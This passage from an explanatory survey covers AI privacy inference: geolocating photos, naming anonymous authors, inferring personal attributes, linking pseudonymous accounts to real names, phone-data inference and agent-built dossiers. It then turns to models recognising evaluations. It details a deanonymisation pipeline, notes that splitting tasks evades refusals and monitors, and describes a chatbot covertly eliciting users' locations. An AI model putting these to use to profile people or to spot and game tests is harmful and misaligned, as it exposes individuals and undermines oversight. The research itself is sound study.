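- tracking people and inferring where they have been
- surveillance by authoritarian governments
- gendered threats
- commercial exploitation of inferred locations
- bias in the underlying data
- psychological and social effects
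- dual use, where a helpful tool also serves harmful purposes

The other four are risks from training data and the release of models; leaks of memorised data; tests of whether a particular item was in the training data; and reconstruction of training data from a model. These would exist even if no model could locate a photograph. The group also warns that people may speak and assemble less freely if any picture of them can reveal where they were.

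According to Deepfake Watch, the company Graylark sold a tool for working out where photographs were taken, then restricted access to "qualified" customers after the news site 404 Media exposed it. Graylark's biggest clients were police forces. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that police could use such a tool to gather evidence on people who are not suspected of a crime.

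### Where models still fail

Models still have difficulty identifying precise addresses. When Mao and colleagues asked models to name the place where they were, the five strongest got the country right 81% to 89% of the time but the street only 27% to 46%. This may be because mass-produced furniture and suburban streets look much the same across large areas, as Alexander's pictures of a student room, a lawn and a house suggest. The picture of the empty plain was easier to place, perhaps because few regions are that flat.

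It is harder to tell where models perform worst, because the tests cover the world unevenly. Street View has little or no imagery of mainland China and much of Russia and Africa. *GeoContext* (2026) notes a similar imbalance in Mapillary, a collection of volunteers' street photographs concentrated in Western Europe and North America. *Not Where You Think* (2026) assembled 525 ordinary photographs without landmarks and aimed for geographic diversity, but 199 are from North America and 39 from Africa. An accuracy of 50% measured on 39 photographs has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so only a very large difference between regions would be detectable.

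### Stated reasons and the cues behind them

A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Talreja and colleagues used a program to score how closely each explanation matched an expert's, from 0 to 100. The experts' explanations averaged 57 when compared with one another, and those of the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. For comparison, a language model told to invent reasons from only the place's name scored 18, and some small models did only slightly better.

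The models often named a place first and then justified it. In a photograph from the Czech Republic, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a roadside post as a German design. In another case it correctly chose Ukraine, but claimed to have searched Google Maps, although it had no tools. Other explanations cited signs that were not in the picture, or a blue sky. Patterson, however, checked o3's remarks about signs and road lines and found most of them accurate.

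A detail in a model's explanation may be accurate without having influenced its guess. The model could mention a real road sign, for example, when it had already recognised the country from the trees. Comparing its explanations with those of experts cannot detect this. Occlusion tests, like those on X-rays, check more directly what influenced the guess. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) applies such a test to a specialised classifier, deleting or restoring the objects that heat maps highlight.

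Such tests can still miss cues that duplicate one another. When Mao and colleagues cut off the top or bottom half of every view, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 33%. Opus could tilt the camera to recover some of the missing view, but it may also have found enough evidence in either half. Talreja and colleagues hope that good explanations will help people hide the details that reveal a location. But if a strong model has several cues that are each enough to identify the location, hiding only the one it names will not work. Image-editing defences such as *GeoCloak* (2026) face the same difficulty.

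## How do models recognise who wrote a text?

A text's style and subject matter both give clues to its author. Style includes habits such as how often the writer uses "since" instead of "because". Subject matter helps because only a few people may write about an obscure topic. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, tries to use style and exclude subject matter. Language models use both, so when a model names an author, it is hard to tell which it relied on.

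### The Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788, Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays under a shared pen name in support of the proposed US constitution. Hamilton and Madison later each claimed to have written the same twelve. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace tried to work out who wrote them by counting words, and published their study in 1964.

The two statisticians relied mainly on function words such as "by", "on" and "to", which writers need for any topic. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison. Words like "war" and "executive" didn't help because they depend on the topic of the essay, Mosteller told The Harvard Crimson. Sentence length didn't help either, because it averaged 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison, according to the magazine Time.

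Bayes' theorem combines the evidence from different words. If the counts are independent, then

odds of Madison over Hamilton = prior odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ,

where each *r* is the probability of one word's count if Madison wrote the essay, divided by its probability if Hamilton did. Suppose a 2,000-word essay never uses "upon". Hamilton would normally have used it about six times and Madison 0.33 times. If the word turns up at random at each man's usual rate, the chance of not seeing it at all is *e*⁻⁶, or 0.25%, for Hamilton and *e*⁻⁰·³³, or 72%, for Madison. This one word favours Madison by nearly 290 to 1.

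Most words are far less informative. If one writer uses a word 12 times per 1,000 and another uses it 10 times, a typical 2,000-word essay by the first contains it 24 times. That count gives odds of only about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the right author. But twenty such words, if independent, together give odds of about 1,800 to 1. Actual odds are less extreme because writers tend to repeat a word they have just used.

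Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve essays. *The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers* argues that many or all of them were collaborations. A method that chooses between two authors may miss this possibility.

### One author among 100,000

Choosing between two authors takes one bit of information, and choosing among 100,000 takes 16.6 bits. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues attempted the larger task with blogs in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012). Earlier work had distinguished about 300 authors by style, according to Narayanan's summary, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012).

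Their program turned each post into about 1,200 numbers, including the frequencies of function words, the share of words in capitals and measures of sentence structure. It removed signatures and ignored words that reveal the topic. The researchers took three posts from a blog and had the program guess which of the 100,000 blogs they came from. Its first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for a random guess, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. With only one post, the first guess was right about 7.5% of the time. When the program answered only if it was confident, 80% of its answers were right, but it identified only 10% of the authors.

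Posts from one blog tend to share a tone and a purpose, which makes them easier to match. The researchers therefore found about 2,000 pairs of blogs, each pair written by one person, and tested whether the program could use one blog to find the other. Accuracy fell to about 12%, so style evidently changes with the setting, though not completely.

This was roughly the limit of stylometry before language models. The method also needed texts by known authors, and it could identify only those authors.

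### Kelsey Piper's test

In April 2026 Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had tested o3 on a beach photograph, gave several chatbots some unpublished writing and asked who the author was. The first sample was 125 words from a draft about a Ukrainian television comedy. These are the answers reported by Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*:

| Text by Piper | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
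|---|---|---|---|
| Political column, 125 words | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K. J. Parker | – |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | – |

Claude might have got Piper's name from her account, so she turned off the chatbot's memory and used its incognito mode. A friend repeated the tests on his own computer, and Piper sent the text through the programming interface, which bypasses the chat app. Claude gave the same answer each time. One reader at first got the wrong names, then realised they came from a list of favourite writers in the reader's settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

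Another reader suggested that Claude names Piper because she is known for playing this guessing game with chatbots. The tests in the table can't exclude this, because a program that always answered "Kelsey Piper" would have passed them all. Some evidence supports the suggestion. One blogger reported that Claude attributed their most popular post to Piper. When Piper submitted messages that a friend had written in a private chat channel, Claude named Piper and another member of the channel. But Claude also recognised other writers, so Piper's reputation can explain only part of the result.

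Topic is a more serious alternative explanation. Piper accepts that the first sample was clearly the start of a political column, which narrows the range of possible authors, and that the college essay described competitive debating, which she had written about before. A reader of Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* noticed the same problem in other reported cases, including one where Claude recognised a mathematician from a text on a niche topic in his field. Topic explains the school report and the fantasy novel less well.

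Claude's own explanations are little help in understanding how it recognises an author. It justified its answer on the film review partly by claiming that effective altruists, members of a charity movement Piper has written about, famously love the film. Piper doubts that they do and thinks the models invent such reasons afterwards.

### Replications and failures

Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Opus 4.7 recognised from two unpublished novels. It needed 1,441 words of a romance and 1,132 words of a science fiction story, about ten times as much text as for Piper's column. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

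Piper and McArdle have published a great deal, and Mills argues in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that the danger is mostly limited to such people. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) gives a partial counterexample. Stevens describes himself as one of the most minor personalities to have written anything on the internet, yet Opus 4.7 reliably named him from a new sample about Brazilian jiu-jitsu, on which he had published almost nothing. In a separate chat, Claude said it did not know who he was.

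Other bloggers had mixed results. One gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini two paragraphs from an unpublished post and an email to the board of a local organisation, and all three models named the writer each time. None of them recognised the writer's college application drafts from 2003, which were 332 to 602 words long. Another blogger tried eight texts. Claude recognised four, and the blogger thought it had done so from their topics. Claude also failed to recognise texts by Piper's friends who had published little under their own names.

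Many wrong guesses were well-known people in the author's community. A Finnish blogger found that Claude's runner-up guesses for his posts were nearly always writers from his own circle, even when their styles were quite different from his. Another Finnish writer in the circle said that Claude kept attributing his work to the blogger.

A model that has to name an author without a list of candidates may give prolific writers higher prior odds (in the sense of Bayes' theorem), because their names and texts appear most often in its training data. If the text shows only that the author is a Finnish member of a certain community, the best guess is the best-known person who fits. This would make obscure writers harder to identify, and well-known writers may be wrongly named as the authors of other people's texts.

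None of these informal tests can give a reliable error rate, because people chose their own samples and surprising successes were probably more likely to reach the public than failures.

### Choosing from a short list

In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (August 2026), Gloire and Mitra tested whether models could identify a scientific paper's last-listed author, who is often the head of the research group. In double-blind review, reviewers and authors do not know each other's identities. The researchers gave the models only the paper's title and abstract, along with five names. One name was correct, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

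The results depended heavily on the other four names:

| Who ranked the names | Source of the other four names | Right author ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Researchers from any field | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Authors of related papers, from Semantic Scholar | 42.3% |
| Llama 3-70B | Authors of related papers, from Semantic Scholar | 40.4% |
| Llama 3-70B | Researchers on closely related topics, from OpenAlex | 37.0% |
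| 20 graduate researchers | Experts in the same field | 11% |

A model choosing among five candidates from any field can identify who wrote a machine-learning paper by eliminating the biologists and economists. Accuracy fell when all five worked on similar topics, but it stayed well above the 20% expected from random guessing.

The human result of 11% is strange because guessing would give 20%, so the difficulty of the task can't explain it alone. The researchers also ranked the right author last in 39% of cases. The other names may have looked more plausible, or the scoring may have counted ties against the participants. The result rests on 100 judgements, five per researcher, and the human test used only machine-learning papers, whereas the models' papers came from many fields. Comparing the models with chance is therefore more informative than comparing them with people, and the models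 did about twice as well as guessing.

Gloire and Mitra first let the models name authors freely, but the answers were too sparse and inconsistent to analyse, and often included people outside the dataset. A model can therefore pick the right name from a list of five even when it can't produce that name without the list.

#### An agent with stylometric tools

*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, February 2026) describes an agent that also relies on a list of candidate authors. The agent uses classical stylometry to measure features such as sentence length, punctuation and the share of words that occur only once, in both the anonymous article and a candidate's known articles. A language model, GPT-4.1, then uses these measurements to judge whether the same person wrote both.

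The simplest task was to decide whether a news article was by one particular journalist, who had written half of the test articles. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.0. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5, and answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. The agent scored 0.827 when it had 500 of the journalist's articles to compare and 0.674 when it had ten. Without the stylometric measurements, the language model scored 0.681 with 500 articles, so most of the improvement came from those measurements. When the agent had to tell ten journalists apart, its score fell to 0.363.

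The agent did much worse when nobody supplied a suspect. Using web search and its own knowledge, it put the right author on a list of 20 candidates in only 1.2% of cases, and its final answer was never right. With a prepared database of journalists and their articles, it listed the right author in 78.1% of cases, but its first guess was right in only 7.8%, and its top three included the right author in 15.6%.

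### Naming an author from memory

The newest models no longer need a list of candidate authors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave each model a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, candidates or writing samples. They sent nearly all requests through programming interfaces. In an early run, Claude Code, a programming tool, had quoted the account holder's email address when asked about a text by that person, the kind of leak Piper had tried to exclude.

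The main test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Only one member of the team, who had helped run the conference, handled this data. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 49%, Gemini 4 Argon 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5%. Even with the full list of reviewers, a random guess would be right about 0.03% of the time.

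The researchers also collected 1,258 new comments from Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under invented usernames. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of the comments and Opus 5.5 for 17%. Linking a username to a real name usually takes other evidence, such as facts the person mentions elsewhere.

Fable 5.2's accuracy depended strongly on how much the author had written or how widely people had read it:

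| Author | Texts that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with no posts in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1–50 posts | 13% |
| Reddit user with more than 500 posts | 69% |
| Fiction writer with no profile on Goodreads, a book-rating site | 4% |
| Fiction writer with 1,000–10,000 Goodreads ratings | 50% |
| Fiction writer with more than 10,000 Goodreads ratings | 100% |

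Mills is therefore right that people who have published little are much safer, but a few hundred comments in one forum may be enough to make someone who isn't famous easy to recognise. Recognition also varies by forum. Fable 5.2 named the writers of 79% of comments in a forum on the programming language C++, but only 13% in one on anthropology. The researchers suggest this may be because AI companies favour programming forums when they choose training data.

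The same pattern appears when the author is another AI model. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of texts by models from eight other companies. It identified the exact model for 64% of texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. Text by recent models had had little time to appear on the web before Fable 5.2 was trained.

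Desai and colleagues also asked the models to rate their familiarity with each person from 0 to 3, given only a name or username. For Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor of which users it could identify (AUC 0.89) than the user's number of recent posts (AUC 0.78). A low rating does not guarantee that a model can't identify someone. Of the 197 accounts that Opus 5.5 identified from real comments, it had not rated 31 as familiar. Stevens had a similar experience when Claude said it did not know him but recognised his writing.

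The models were also right more often when they reported higher confidence. On the texts from public sources, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall, but 87% of the time when it reported confidence of at least 25%. About a quarter of its answers met this threshold. Someone who acted only on those answers would make far fewer false accusations than the overall accuracy suggests, but about one in eight accusations would still be false.

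### Style or subject matter?

Gloire and Mitra attribute their result to how researchers choose and frame problems. Accuracy dropped when the candidates were similar, which supports this explanation. But an abstract also contains its author's phrasing, so the study did not completely rule out style.

Desai and colleagues tried to measure how much a text's topic helps models recognise its author, using 34 new papers on language technology. When Opus 5.5 was given five keywords and asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, it included one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases, so the broad topic is clearly not enough. With the title and abstract, the figure rose to 53%. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote the paper, it was right 76% of the time. The increase from 53% to 76% does not measure style alone, because a full paper describes the topic in more detail than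 an abstract and often cites the authors' earlier work. In reviews from public journals, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 80% of the time if the review cited the reviewer's own work, and 17% if it did not.

Rewriting a text changes its style but keeps most of its content. When another model reworded a set of private peer reviews, Opus 5.5's and Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy at identifying the reviewers fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Style therefore seems to matter more for recognising who wrote a review, and content for recognising who wrote a paper.

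The balance between topic and style affects who is at risk. When someone writes anonymously about a subject they never mention in public, a model gets few clues from topic and has to rely on style, which changes between settings, as the paired blogs showed. An engineer who comments anonymously on a dispute in a small professional field gives both kinds of clue, and may be unable to make the point without details that only a few people know.

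## What can models work out about a person from posts, phones and scattered traces?

A forum comment can reveal its writer's age, job or home town even to a reader who does not recognise the writer's style. Staab and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how well language models infer such attributes. They took 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and labelled each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth where they could. To protect the writers, the researchers did the labelling themselves instead of hiring contractors, which took about 112 hours. They then compared the models' guesses with the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of.

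An invented comment shows how clues combine: "Twenty years since my own schoolies week, and tonight I'm marking Year 12 essays while my husband watches the footy." Schoolies week is a holiday that Australian teenagers take after their final school exams, so the writer probably grew up in Australia. School-leavers are usually 17 or 18, so twenty years later the writer is probably 37 or 38. Marking Year 12 essays means the writer is almost certainly a secondary school teacher, which implies a degree and a middling income. The writer has a husband, so is probably a woman. "Footy" doesn't narrow down the city, because Australians use the word for different sports in different states. Parts of this could be wrong, since the writer may have rounded the twenty years or moved to London.

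GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models:

| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The income figure is based on 40 labels, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points. With three guesses per attribute, overall accuracy rose from 85.5% to 95.2%, but three guesses are bound to include the right answer for sex.

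The models cost about a hundredth as much as the human labellers and took 1/240 of the time, which would cut 112 hours of work to about 28 minutes. They rarely refused. Google's models refused most often, for 10.7% of requests, and many of those requests involved comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different safety filter.

This test could not show a model outperforming people, because it treated people's labels as the correct answers. If the labellers misjudged someone's age, a model that got it right was marked wrong, and the test left out any attributes the labellers missed. This design partly explains why the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) concluded from the results that the risk is not unique to language models, which only speed it up.

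One result suggests that the model has an advantage over the labellers. The labellers could see which forum a comment came from, such as one for residents of Houston, and could use search engines for the hardest cases, while the models saw only the comments. GPT-4 still inferred many of the 51 labels for which the labellers had needed the forum's name.

A chatbot can also ask for missing clues. Staab and colleagues simulated 224 conversations in which a friendly chatbot secretly tried to learn the user's location, age and sex. It guessed right 59% of the time, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal these facts. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

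### Linking an account to a name

Knowing that someone is a married 37-year-old Australian teacher is not enough to identify them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a system of four agents that work together to profile pseudonymous users. According to Lermen and colleagues, however, that system still relied on manual LinkedIn searches to connect the profiles to real people. Lermen's team automated the whole process.

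Deanonymisation means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous record to a real person. A language model can do this from ordinary posts, whereas earlier programs needed data in a fixed format. In the best-known earlier case, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

For their main test, Lermen and colleagues found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. They then tried, in four stages, to find each profile owner's account among those of about 89,000 active users.

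In the extract stage, a language model reads a user's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as a past employer or a hobby. The search stage converts each summary into an embedding and retrieves the accounts whose embeddings are most similar. This takes little enough computation to run on every account, but the correct match is often near the top of the list rather than first.

In the reason stage, a model compares the retrieved accounts with the LinkedIn profile in detail and picks one or none. Two people can share a profession, but they are less likely to also share a small employer and an unusual hobby. The calibrate stage gives each match a confidence score, so an attacker can discard doubtful matches.

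The share of people identified depended on the method and on how many errors the attacker would accept:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical method, adapted from the Netflix case | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

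At 99% precision, the best version correctly identified about 445 of the 987 people and named the wrong account for four or five others. The classical method identified one person. Most of the gain at this precision came from reasoning, because the similarity of two summaries doesn't reliably show whether they describe the same person.

The 0.1% figure understates how well the classical method matches accounts. The method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It was also designed for film ratings, so Lermen and colleagues ran a second comparison with 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in a large general forum and in smaller specialised ones. Each method had to match a user's activity in the general forum to their activity in the specialised ones, using the films they mentioned and the ratings their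 comments implied. At 99% precision, the language models identified 2.8% of users and the classical method identified none.

In the film test, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for users who had mentioned only one film in both halves to 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

A third test split each Reddit user's history into two parts a year apart, as if the user had abandoned one account and later opened another. The researchers replaced the similarity scores with a ranking, in which a model repeatedly compared two proposed matches and chose the more plausible one. The ranking raised recall at every level of precision. With 10,000 candidates to choose from, the full method identified about a third of users at 99% precision.

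#### When most people have no account to find

Like the 338 forum users, everyone in these tests had a matching account. If only a share *π* of people have one, the earlier formula for precision needs an extra term for people matched to the wrong account:

precision = *πt* / (*πt* + *πm* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Here *t* is the share of people with a match whom the method identifies correctly, and *m* is the share it assigns to a wrong account. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of people without a match whom it assigns to an account anyway. If *t* is 45% and *m* and *f* are both 1%, precision is 98% when everyone has a match, but only 31% when one person in 100 does.

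A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms. Lermen and colleagues report that their method could identify at least 9% of the people with a match, at 90% precision, when only one person in 10,000 had one. By the formula, this requires a false-alarm rate of at most one in a million. The team measured that rate on 5,000 people without a match, far too few to confirm a rate that low. Even with no false alarms among those 5,000, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, in which case only about 1.5% of the names the method gave would be right.

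#### Interviews with scientists

The team's other method, the web-searching agent, correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, it identified between 25% and 52% of people, and between 72% and 90% of the names it gave were correct.

The most realistic test used interviews with 125 scientists about how they use AI. Anthropic had published the interviews after removing some details. Lermen and colleagues ran the agent on interviews with 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11 people and gave no name for the other 22, in some cases because the model refused. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and two wrong, but had no confirmed identities to check them against. In an earlier study, Li identified six of 24 scientists from the same collection, about the same success rate as Lermen's agent (25% compared with 27%).

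The researchers acknowledge that their Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. People who link to their LinkedIn page probably mention their employer and city more freely than people who fear exposure. The researchers also left details such as institutions and interests in the profiles.

They therefore accept that their recall figures may be too high, but argue that the error rate should be the same for secretive people, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about them. Even if that is true, precision would fall, because the attacker would make fewer right guesses and just as many wrong ones.

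### What a phone reveals

People choose what to post, but they may not remember what is on their phones. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) studied what an app could infer once a user gives it access to phone data. In the study, 465 adults in the United States installed an app that read their contacts, calendar, current location and ten photographs. Two freely downloadable language models from Meta drew inferences from the data, and the system selected five per person that seemed likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate.

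Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate and 16.7% as somewhat accurate. They rated 13.1% as somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate, and were neutral about the rest.

Some results required little inference. One calendar contained an event celebrating two months on Concerta, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and the model concluded that the user had ADHD. In other cases the model combined weaker clues. For example, it suggested that a user, or someone close to them, had a child with special needs because the user's contact list included a speech therapist and a physical therapist.

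The inferences often concerned people who had not installed the app and had no say in what participants agreed to share. For example, the model inferred a pregnancy from a participant's calendar entry for an ultrasound scan, and the participant confirmed that a sister-in-law was expecting a baby.

The accuracy ratings are hard to interpret because some statements were easy to get right. About a quarter referred to "you or someone close to you", which covers many people, and others would fit millions of suburban homeowners. Radway and colleagues compare their results with a study in which data brokers were right 24.4% of the time, but the brokers had a different task: placing people in the correct group by age and gender. Wrong assumptions about income made up a third of the inaccuracies that participants described. The model often assumed, for example, that someone in a rich neighbourhood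 was rich.

However, a company could probably do better than this system, which had only ten photographs per person and about three minutes of computing time. The two studies also measured different things, since the models in *Beyond Memorization* had to answer set questions, while the system in the phone study could choose what to infer and leave out anything doubtful.

Participants reported being comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences and 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Some worried about what others might do with a false label. After seeing the results, participants were less willing to give apps access to each of the four kinds of data, and the change was largest for photographs. One participant was surprised by the conclusions but wrote that "it was easy to see how they obtained the information".

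Lermen and colleagues cite a study of mobile phone data in which four points in time and space were enough to single out 95% of people. Companies called data brokers collect and sell records of people's movements. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) describe AI agents as a growing threat to the people in these records and argue that the public does not widely recognise the risk.

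### Agents and private investigators

The agent in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) had to find its own data, whereas the models in the studies of posts and phones were given prepared data. It answered intrusive questions about the families, relationships and whereabouts of consenting volunteers, using only sources that anyone can query online. It matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost.

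爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives details of this comparison. Three experienced private investigators and the agent each researched seven volunteers and answered 88 questions in total. The investigators could use their usual professional tools, including AI. After about four hours per case, they scored 55% on average, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16 and 78% for $70.

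The agent also wrote long dossiers on about 140 people, at roughly $100 each, and 89 of them read and rated their own. Paleka and colleagues report that these participants found the dossiers highly accurate, and that their median estimate of the time a person would need to do the same work was 30 hours. According to 爱范儿, the average accuracy rating was 8.2 out of 10, 80% of participants found at least one item shocking, and the median participant was surprised or shocked by 11 items.

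Several of these findings came from combining facts that seemed harmless on their own. The agent put together the timelines of one volunteer's past and present relationships and found that they overlapped, which revealed an affair. It worked out another volunteer's home address from the family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and included the house number. The volunteer wrote, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet".

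爱范儿 reports that 97% of participants found at least one mistake in the dossiers. The dossiers were about 12,800 words long, so this is compatible with a high average rating. The agent identified a family cat with its own Facebook account as a volunteer's sister. It also wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, a claim that person thought could destroy a career. Readers may well believe such errors after confirming many true statements in the same dossier.

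One volunteer tried to mislead the agent by planting harmless false information, including a changed birth year and an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent noted that the person seemed to be deliberately obscuring their identity. The girlfriend was the only decoy that had any effect, and it only made the agent use 5% more of its budget on checking. This was a test on one person, so other decoys might work better.

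### Lower cost or greater skill?

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models threaten privacy mainly by making investigations cheaper, and not necessarily by exceeding human ability, since their agents used clues that a good investigator would also recognise. Similarly, one participant in the phone study could easily follow the model's conclusions.

The $16 result is the most direct evidence because human investigators and the agent answered the same questions about the same volunteers. The volunteers also knew the true answers, so the agent could in principle outperform the investigators, which Staab's design did not allow.

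The agent's final score of 78% fits the argument less well. It answered about 20 more of the 88 questions correctly than the investigators did, at a quarter of their cost. But the investigators stopped after about four hours, and they might have caught up with several days and permission to phone people or knock on doors. So the test shows that the agent could find more than investigators working within ordinary limits, but not that it could find things they would never have found. Seven volunteers are also too few to show how large the advantage would be for other people.

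GPT-4's broad knowledge makes it harder to separate its advantage in cost from its advantage in skill. A labeller who has never been to Houston may miss a local phrase that a resident would recognise. GPT-4 was trained on text about Houston, Melbourne and thousands of other places, so it could outdo any one labeller using only facts that some people already knew. Hiring a local expert for every comment would close the gap, but it would be too expensive.

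Scale can also make a task impractical for people, even when it is possible in principle. Comparing 987 LinkedIn profiles with 89,000 accounts makes about 88 million possible pairs. At one minute per pair, checking them all would take one person more than 700 years of full-time work. Investigators would look for shortcuts, as the search stage does, but some tasks would still take too long.

The argument from cost fits the use of biographical clues better than it fits some other abilities. Before neural networks, nobody could reliably tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph at any price, and most readers also seem unable to name the author of one anonymous text among thousands.

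### What practical obscurity protected

Making investigations easier is dangerous even if models have no skill that people lack. Scattered facts about a person used to be hard to gather, and the law has recognised the value of this "practical obscurity". Paleka and colleagues cite a 2014 ruling in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debts from its search results. The court accepted that combining public sources can interfere with privacy. US courts have reasoned similarly about long-term tracking of people's movements, even where anyone could have observed each trip.

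Participants estimated that a dossier would take 30 hours, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rates, according to 爱范儿. A budget of $1 million would pay for about 450 such investigations by people, or 10,000 by the agent. The 30-hour estimate may be wrong, but even a much smaller saving would make more people worth investigating. A stalker, employer or government that could once afford to investigate only a few people could investigate everyone on a list.

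Checking the results also costs money, and someone who pays $100 for a dossier is unlikely to pay an investigator to verify it. More searches will therefore also leave more people with false claims on file. 爱范儿 reports that participants thought 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm.

AI companies can train models to refuse such requests. Of the study's participants, 42% thought assistants should usually refuse and 14% thought they should usually help. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals or monitoring will be enough, because their method divides the work into summarising, searching and ranking, and each step looks like ordinary use.

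Whether models also exceed human skill matters to anyone judging their own exposure. In an online post about their study, Lermen and colleagues advise people with pseudonymous accounts to ask whether a team of smart investigators could work out who they are. This is a good test if models only lower the cost of an investigation, and a company could apply it to a dataset by hiring such a team. But if agents regularly find what investigators miss, an account or dataset could pass the test and still reveal people's identities.

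## What do test prompts and seemingly meaningless numbers reveal to a model?

Prompts and data can reveal how they were produced. The wording of a prompt may show that an evaluator wrote it, and a list of numbers may hold traces of the program that generated it. A model can recognise a test while reading it, and one model worked out the method behind some numbers that a US agency generated in the 1990s. In two other cases, the hidden information affected a model only when researchers trained it on the data. One model picked up another's preferences among animals from lists of numbers, and a second model learned which city an invented name stood for.

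### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that an input comes from a test and not from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends their work. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were from tests. The best AUC was 0.83 overall, below the human baseline of 0.92. For transcripts of agents at work, the best AUC was 0.95.

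Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each transcript, a model answered up to five questions with two possible answers, and its score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors in the study. The transcripts differ from those of 2025, so the scores are not directly comparable with that year's. Models released since the study, such as Claude Opus 5.5, may well score higher.

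Models may earn part of these scores by recognising which model wrote a transcript. In a side experiment, six models judged real-use transcripts that the same six had generated, and all of them rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in the answers. If a benchmark took its real conversations from Claude and its tests from GPT models, a model could seem good at spotting tests just by recognising Claude's style. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same family as the model under test. The AUCs for the 12 models are not corrected for this.

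#### Cues that give a test away

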